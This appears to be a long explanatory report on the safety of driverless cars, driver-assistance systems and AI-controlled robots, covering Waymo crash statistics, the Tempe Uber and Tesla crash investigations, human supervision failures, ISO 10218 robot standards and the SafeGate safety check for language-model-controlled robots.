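Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement about whether people would call the police is subjective. They found signs of police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had coded "yes", 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, so their coding was reasonable but imperfect. A harsh test is to apply that 16% to the 308 driverless Waymo crashes coded "no", which adds 49 crashes to the 64 already counted. The rate rises to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

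### The arithmetic of deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles may not be enough to establish their rate. Suppose a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when *rn* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after *n* miles without a fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

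The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this calculation for driverless cars in 2016. With a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at between about 1.1 and 1.4. At 1.4, the distance would be 214 million miles.

All those miles would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take far more. At 95% confidence, the margin of error on a count of *k* deaths is about 1.96√*k*, which is 20% of the count when *k* is 96. At RAND's death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so its fleet covered about 51 million in the next three months. At that pace,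 the fleet would need more than 40 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, and a safer fleet would need longer because deaths would be less frequent.

Waymo itself says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them. A rough one is possible. Westword, a Denver newspaper, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, the last of them in Dallas in August 2026. In the two earlier ones, human drivers ran into the back of an empty Waymo, once in standing traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a car park. (Waymo's "serious" category includes deaths, so these two presumably account for two of its three serious crashes.)

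In the institute's data, human drivers on comparable roads were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in six fatal crashes by June 2026 instead of two. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, chance would still produce two or fewer crashes about 6% of the time, so the difference narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

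A different benchmark could change the result in either direction. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that the company found drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

Simulation can help make up for the shortage of miles driven. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. But the sample included only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so the study could not reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only the software would cause.

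### The Dallas crash

*Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* describes a crash in Dallas late on 7 August 2026, using details released by Waymo and the police. A man was crossing Maple Avenue away from a crosswalk when an SUV travelling at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him and threw him more than 30 feet into the oncoming lane, where an empty Waymo was approaching. The Waymo had been driving at 24 mph when it detected him about 150 feet away, and it had begun to slow down in case he crossed into its lane.

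A pedestrian died in hospital after a crash in Dallas that involved an SUV and a Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo had slowed to about 5 miles per hour by the time the man landed in its lane. The police said that nobody was at fault. Axios wrote that the SUV and then the Waymo struck him, while FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reported that he hit the left rear of the Waymo.

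The Waymo was involved in this death because it touched the victim. It caused the death only if he would have lived had the car behaved differently. Nothing published so far suggests that he would have, although nobody has reported how much the second impact added to his injuries. The Cruise crash in San Francisco began in the same way, but the robotaxi clearly made things worse by dragging the woman.

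Crash databases include any crash that involved a driverless car, whether or not the car was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report on a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. The cyclist was seriously injured, and the report lists the crash under Waymo's name. In Phoenix that November, a fast-moving oncoming car hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* cites a local report that the person in critical condition was the driver of the oncoming car.

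Teoh and colleagues judged from the accounts in the federal reports that a Waymo was or might have been the main contributor to 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. In 2025, Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious recent crashes. The one that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off, which had nothing to do with AI.

Counting the crashes a driverless car is involved in can also miss harm that the car causes. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. It would therefore exclude injuries like those of the bus passengers in Tallinn, as well as the death of a patient whose ambulance a robotaxi had blocked.

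The number of deaths Waymo has caused can't be directly compared with the American average, because the average includes deaths regardless of which driver was at fault. If Waymo has caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as that average. But a fair comparison would also exclude crashes in which the human driver was blameless, and no public database makes that easy.

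### Freeways, empty cars and drunk drivers

Critics object that the comparison covers only easy driving. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts complain the cars stay on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is fair for the streets it covers. Leaving freeways out doesn't obviously favor Waymo, since human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. But nobody can use these figures to predict how the cars will do on freeways, which Waymo's fleet has temporarily stopped using because of a recall, or in snow, which rarely falls in any of the five areas.

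Waymo also pools crash data from every version of its software since 2020, so a good average could hide a bad update. The running total shows no sign that safety has declined. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% after about 170 million miles, 94% after 220 million and 95% after 271 million. But the fleet drives about 17 million miles a month and, at its usual rate, has a serious crash only about once every five months, so if an update doubled that rate, nobody would notice for a long time. Minor injuries would give an earlier warning, because the fleet has about 11 injury crashes a month and a jump to 22 would stand out.

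A stronger objection is that a driverless car has no driver to injure and often has no passengers. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the others. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, have fallen just as much as injuries. That is a convincing answer about the quality of the driving.

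Even with a lower crash rate, robotaxis could increase injury crashes by adding traffic. The overall effect depends on how many human-driven miles they replace. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, 100 robotaxi miles produce as many injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles, so the service reduces injury crashes if every 100 of its miles replace more than 18 driven by people. That seems likely even with many empty trips, but the crash data cannot confirm it. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its service led to more crashes, but this is the wrong calculation because it uses total mileage rather than the human-driven miles replaced.

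The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues call the comparison legitimate because it reflects how people actually drive, but distinguish it from a comparison with how well people could drive. No one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. If impaired drivers accounted for half of the 58 expected serious crashes and hardly any of the miles, sober drivers would still have had about 29 over the same distance, compared with Waymo's three. Scanlon and colleagues also found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than human drivers at every time of day, including the hours when few drivers are drunk.

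Finally, Waymo's researchers produced most of these studies. The methods have passed peer review, and anyone can check the list of crashes against NHTSA's files. Hiding a crash would be a serious risk after what happened to Cruise. The institute's study is more independent but not fully, because two of its three authors had worked with Waymo staff to write guidelines for such comparisons.

Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because injured people file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars, which had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers of recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo collaborated on this study too, with the reinsurer Swiss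 Re.

The mileage is the weakest part of the evidence because it comes only from Waymo, even in the institute's study. But if Waymo had reported twice its true mileage, its serious-crash rate would still be about a tenth of the human rate.

### Operators that do not publish their mileage

For other companies, researchers can count crashes but usually cannot calculate a rate. The institute found 50 crashes worth reporting to the police for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including crashes with a human supervisor on board. Without a rate, Zoox's 10 crashes don't show whether it is safer than Waymo or much more dangerous.

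California's regulators collected some mileage data when the services were new. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the data to compare driverless cars in San Francisco and found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo. The comparison covered about a million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, too few to draw any conclusions about serious injuries.

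Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that companies have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless operation from 2021 to 2024. Such a comparison can help engineers find a weakness, but it is easy to misread. If a company eliminated all its junction crashes and changed nothing else, rear-end crashes would make up a larger share of its total, and the company might seem to have a new problem with them.

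Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and place, and to state whether a human was supervising. They also warn that reading accounts one by one will become impractical as fleets grow. NHTSA's amended order has reduced the number of trivial reports, but it still doesn't require companies to disclose how far their cars have driven.

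## Does a human supervisor make a dangerous system safe?

The robotaxis in Waymo's crash record have nobody at the wheel, but many more cars use driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human has to watch the road. Companies testing driverless systems also often put a person in the driver's seat. A supervisor can prevent harm only with enough time, enough information and the power to stop the machine. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine gets better.

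### Why people watch badly

Automation complacency means paying too little attention to a system because it usually works. It differs from automation bias, the excessive trust in a machine's output that may have misled the reviewers of the British English tests. A complacent driver looks at a phone, while a driver with automation bias may see a stopped lorry and assume that the car is about to brake.

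Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated complacency in a 1993 experiment. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while a program dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any faults the program missed. They caught about 82% of the missed faults when the program's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. Volunteers who only monitored the engine did well in both conditions, so divided attention was at least part of the problem.

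People supervising an automated car can crash even when they are watching the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, not realising that they had to act.

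A human supervisor also needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control of an automated car at 70 miles per hour. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and longer on average if they had been reading. People would probably react faster in an emergency, which the study didn't include. But a car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds, and a designer who plans for the average driver will leave the slowest without enough time.

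A better machine can therefore cause more accidents. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of them, resulting in one accident every 100,000 miles. If an update reduces the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 20% of them, there is one accident every 50,000 miles.

Responsibility can also become unclear. If the engineers count on the driver to catch the software's errors, and the driver counts on the software, both may fail to guard against the same danger.

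### The death in Tempe

An Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software and one human operator. The woman, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the vehicle's data:

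| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
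| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her, and the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

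The sensors were working, but each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this and relied on its operators to handle it, using motorised dummies to train them.

A rule meant to prevent false alarms kept the software from braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second in case the danger proved false or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when this wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it would only make the impact less severe.

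Another rule limited how quickly the braking could build up, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Uber later removed the wait and let the braking build up four times as fast. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under the new rules, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour instead of 39.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

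Uber had removed or neglected three other safeguards:

- **Volvo's emergency braking.** Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre also found that the car could avoid a dummy with a bicycle, or slow down considerably before hitting it.
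- **The second operator.** Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test vehicles.
- **Checks on the operators.** A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually after a complaint, they found 18 people who had broken the phone rule in less than a year. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

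The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The operator broke a rule she knew, but she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching. Its safety plan should not have depended on each of 254 operators staying alert through every shift.

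### Inattentive drivers in Teslas

Tesla has two main driver-assistance systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also make turns and drive on city streets. Both require the driver to watch the road at all times.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that in crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see these vehicles for an average of eight seconds before impact. Many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash.

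NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time the investigation closed. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people in total. For 109 of these, investigators could tell how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with ten seconds or more. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on braking.

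Drivers cannot supervise a car if they do not know which tasks it has stopped doing. In another 111 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept driving while nobody steered. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering.

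NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system they could use almost anywhere. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control. In its closing summary, the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and said this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

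These figures do not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. The investigators studied crashes, and nobody counted the times drivers intervened successfully. Tesla also learned mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag.

### What the recall changed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. Teslarati reports that the update added checks on drivers when they use automatic steering outside controlled-access highways or approach traffic controls, and that it suspends the feature for those who repeatedly fail to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had the update by January 2026.

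A recall can be completed without being effective. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update worked, after further crashes and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and notes that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it. The 20 crashes cannot show whether the update helped without the mileage driven before and after it. But drivers should not have to opt in to a safeguard against their own inattention.

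FSD is supposed to warn the driver when sun glare or dust reduces its cameras' visibility too much. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of them. NHTSA escalated the investigation in March 2026. It covers 3.2 million cars, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

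Outsiders often cannot judge new cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes crashes found in federal filings that leave out much of what happened.

### The death in Katy

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76, inside her home. The driver was using FSD on a residential street that ended at a junction where he had to turn right, but the car went straight on.

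NTSB's preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, shows that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 miles per hour when it crashed, on a street with a limit of 30. Shepardson (2026) points out in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that these findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's actions caused the crash.

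The report does not explain why he pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says that he told the police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches about FSD not being aggressive enough. Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) notes that, according to the police report, he was not drunk. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy. The charge does not establish his guilt, and the searches do not show what he was doing in the seconds before the crash.

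The NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the crash and said that all aspects remained under investigation, so The Next Web went too far when it summarised the report as a finding that the driver, not FSD, had caused the crash. NHTSA is also investigating. Neither agency has said whether the car could have detected an unresponsive driver, or whether it should have obeyed a fully pressed accelerator while heading for a house.

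In Tempe and in most of the Autopilot crashes, the human failed to correct the machine, but in Katy the human overrode it and made things far worse. A driver needs to be able to override the software, but that does not mean every override should have unlimited effect. Responsibility can also be shared. In the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, a driver using Autopilot had his foot on the accelerator, and a jury still held Tesla partly liable.

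### Comparing the remedies

Eye-tracking is better than checking for hands on the wheel, because the early Autopilot investigation showed that drivers can pass a hands-on-wheel check without paying attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator and report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These cameras would very probably have caught someone watching television, but they would not have helped the 28% of drivers in the test-track study who looked at the obstacle and still hit it.

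**Escalating alerts** can bring back a driver whose mind has wandered. They worked in the test-track study, but only in the sense that drivers looked at the road. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the Uber software signalled that it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. But software can only warn of a danger it has recognised. In Tempe it did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the alarm sounded a second later. The FSD crashes in glare followed a similar pattern. Alerts based on the driver's behaviour do not have this weakness, because the car can detect distraction long before it detects a hazard.

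**Limits on where and how fast the system works** do not rely on anyone's attention. When Uber resumed testing, it lowered its test cars' top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, which shortened braking distance by about 69%. A location limit would have addressed crashes such as one in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across a rural highway. NHTSA had criticised Autopilot for working in too many places, but Tesla's recall mostly added checks on the driver. None of these investigations compared crash rates with and without a location limit, so the evidence for limits comes mainly from physics and individual crashes.

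**Removing the human role** eliminates both the inattentive supervisor and the driver who floors the accelerator. Waymo's crash record shows that this can work very well. But Waymo's cars have several other layers of protection, so its record does not show that any company can get the same result by taking out the steering wheel. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will examine how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards, including whether Tesla treated some standards as inapplicable. Because certification is a legal question, a car could pass the audit and still drive badly.

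Of these remedies, speed limits and eye-tracking are the easiest to add to a car with a human driver. The car should also have independent emergency braking, because no human can be relied on in the last second. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies to resolve the technical conflict that had led it to switch off Volvo's braking system, and it kept the system on.

### When supervision reduces harm

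A supervisor needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act. A robotaxi's remote assistants rarely have that much time before a crash, though they may afterwards. If a system can kill within two seconds, engineers should assess its risk as though nobody were supervising it.

The supervisor also needs information from sources other than the machine. A driver can look through the windscreen, but a reviewer who sees only a "fraud" flag has little to check it against. Military operators who approve targets recommended by software have the same difficulty. Showing the supervisor how the system classifies an object can help, but someone would have to watch the display to notice that it keeps changing from "vehicle" to "bicycle".

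Finally, supervisors need the authority to stop the machine and must be able to use it easily. Cruise's remote staff could not veto the manoeuvre that dragged a woman in San Francisco. A workplace can also discourage supervisors from using authority they formally have. If they have to explain every unnecessary stop to a manager, but nobody asks about the stops they should have made, they will learn to let the machine run.

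## How are AI-controlled robots kept from injuring people?

A factory robot can swing its arm into a worker faster than a supervisor could press a button, so factories have traditionally kept people away from moving robots. A fence surrounds the robot, and an interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate. If something gets past the fence, people can press an emergency-stop button. None of these devices relies on the robot's software making a good decision, so they work just as well when AI controls the robot.

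### How robots have killed workers

A fence around a robot doesn't protect workers who have to go inside it. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched official records of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved a robot. In 34 of the 41 cases the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 of the 41 it was moving under its own power when it struck or crushed the worker. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the specific task in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

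In 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting it down, and the arm struck and killed them. Another worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. The standard protection is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and padlocks the switch before going in, so that neither a colleague nor a program can restart the machine. But a lockout can take longer than clearing a jam, which tempts people to skip it.

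Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, but Layne could not calculate a rate without a count of robots in American workplaces.

Most injuries are much less serious. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. One was for a death and six were for permanent total disability. The study also counted falls and strained backs, so it includes claims in which the robot had no power, almost a fifth of the total. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped, though their data can't separate the effect of the standards from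 that of other changes.

Robots without a cage accounted for 336 claims and caged robots for 150. It was unclear in another 590 claims whether there was a cage, and the study does not give the number of caged and uncaged robots in Ohio, so these figures don't show that removing a cage doubles the risk.

These accidents also happened mostly in factories. According to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, 355 of the 369 accidents reported in Korea between 2009 and 2019 happened in manufacturing. Such accidents are poor evidence about the safety of a robot that chooses its own actions in a home kitchen.

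### Sharing a workspace without a fence

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes a revision that took nearly eight years. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the old edition will probably lapse in spring 2027, and every manufacturer will likely have gaps to close by then.

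The revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three methods from it. In one, a person guides the robot by hand. In the other two, the robot moves by itself near people but either limits how hard it can hit them or keeps a safe distance from them.

**Power and force limiting** allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. Engineers set a maximum force for each part of the body and work out how slowly the robot must move to stay below it. If the body behaves like a spring, the highest permissible speed is

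v = F ÷ √(μk)

where *F* is the maximum force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* is an effective mass that combines the moving parts of the robot with the part of the body they hit. Suppose the limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the effective mass is 8 kilograms. The robot may then move at 0.63 metres per second. With four times the effective mass, it would have to move at half that speed. If the robot could trap someone against a wall, the limit has to be lower, because the person can't move away.

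The calculation is for blunt contact. A knife puts the same force on a tiny area, so an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can kill with a blade. Engineers therefore have to assess the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists requirements for "collaborative applications" among the revision's main changes. The revision also creates a class of very weak robots that can have less reliable safety controls, but most industrial robots fall outside it.

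**Speed and separation monitoring** is meant to stop the robot before a person can reach it. Sensors track the distance between them, and the robot slows down or stops if the distance falls below a minimum *S*:

S = h(t + T) + vt + B + C + Z

- *h* is the speed at which the person approaches.
- *t* is the reaction time, from detection to the start of braking.
- *T* is the time the robot then takes to stop.
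- *v* is the robot's speed towards the person.
- *B* is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- *C* is the intrusion allowance, which is how far a hand or arm could reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.
- *Z* is the measurement error in the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and, if it brakes steadily, another 0.15 metres while braking. Adding an intrusion allowance of 0.2 metres and a measurement error of 0.1 metres gives a total of 1.19 metres, or about 1.2.

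More than half of that distance comes from the person's walking. Slowing the robot still helps, because it stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the minimum falls to 0.79 metres. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need 1.75 metres, so a system designed for walking speed would not reliably protect a person who runs.

A separate program can check the distance between a robot and a person without using any information about the robot's task. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for an overhead robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse.

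### Gentle movements with deadly results

Newer robots can take instructions in ordinary language. A language model, or a vision-language model that also processes camera images, turns an instruction like "bring the pan to the table" into a sequence of actions. Conventional software then moves the robot's arm.

Suppose the pan is full of hot oil and a toddler is in the room. The robot moves slowly, keeps its distance from the child and puts the pan down gently, so it stays within every limit on force and separation. But it leaves the handle sticking out over the edge of the table, and a minute later the child pulls it and suffers burns that could be fatal. Neither method under ISO 10218 by itself measures this danger, which comes from what the robot was carrying and where it put it down.

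The language model might detect this danger, but it is too slow to replace the separation monitor. In the example above, every extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the minimum distance. A robot therefore needs a fast, simple controller for its movements and a slower check on whether it should do the task at all.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built such a check, called SafeGate. It works in six stages:

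1. A language model lists possible hazards. It considers the command alone, then the room, then the person the robot is serving, and looks each time for physical, psychological and operational hazards and for dangerous after-effects. It also lists important facts that are missing.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template, written by humans, that specifies how to prevent it.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens next. They reject a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and defer it to a human if a hazard has no template or a critical fact is missing. Otherwise they authorise it.
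4. The system combines the templates into a "contract" for the task. This contains conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that make the robot abort.
5. A program checks the planned actions against the contract before the robot moves.
6. A monitor keeps checking during the task and halts the robot if it breaks a condition.

For the pan, the contract might forbid the robot from releasing a hot object within a child's reach. If nobody has told the system whether children are present, it should ask.

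Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 invented commands, which also serve as a small benchmark of physical-safety judgement. They compared SafeGate, which used GPT-4o, with two language models on their own and with two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against constraints. The counts below follow from the published results:

| System | Safe commands authorised (of 83) | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Ambiguous commands deferred (of 46) |
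|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Cannot defer |

(The columns add up to 229 commands. The published percentages fit 46 ambiguous commands, not 47.)

SafeGate's structure made GPT-4o far more useful without letting any unsafe command through. It blocked six safe commands, rejecting two and deferring four. Usefulness matters for safety as well as convenience, because people will switch off a safety check that stops a robot from doing harmless tasks such as fetching a towel.

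SafeGate's handling of ambiguous commands is worrying. It deferred only 13 of the 46, while GPT-4o on its own deferred 42. One example is a command to take a bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom, when the system doesn't know what is in the bottle. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate could resolve some of these cases by reasoning, but they don't report how many of the other 33 it authorised and how many it rejected. They acknowledge that its deferral needs more work.

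Zero failures in 100 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. This bound assumes real commands resemble the invented ones, and the same team produced both the benchmark and the first set of templates. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models than the two in the table, so the scores are better evidence that the structure helps than they are of what today's models can do.

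In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. In ten of these tasks, as with the pan, the robot could finish safely but would leave something dangerous behind, and RoboGuard authorised all ten. But every task in this test was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have had a perfect score. Obi and colleagues also tried the later stages on a real robot and report that these worked well, but give no numbers.

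The design has a weakness that more testing would not remove. The rules in the third stage are fixed, but they apply only to hazards that a language model has listed. If the model leaves the child off the list, no rule applies and the system authorises the task. Halting is not always safe either, since a robot that stops while holding hot oil over a child leaves the child in danger.

### Humanoids and the danger of switching off

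Cutting the power makes most factory robots safe, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright on two legs. If a 70-kilogram humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules, almost half the energy of the loaded warehouse robot that could pin a worker against a rack. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone standing 1.7 metres away. That is well outside the 1.2 metres calculated above, because the separation formula assumes that a robot stays put once it has stopped.

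The American company Agility Robotics explains in *Built for the Real World* that it first relied on a remote emergency stop for its humanoid robot, Digit, and then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with that controller failed, Digit fell over, so the safety equipment had created a new hazard.

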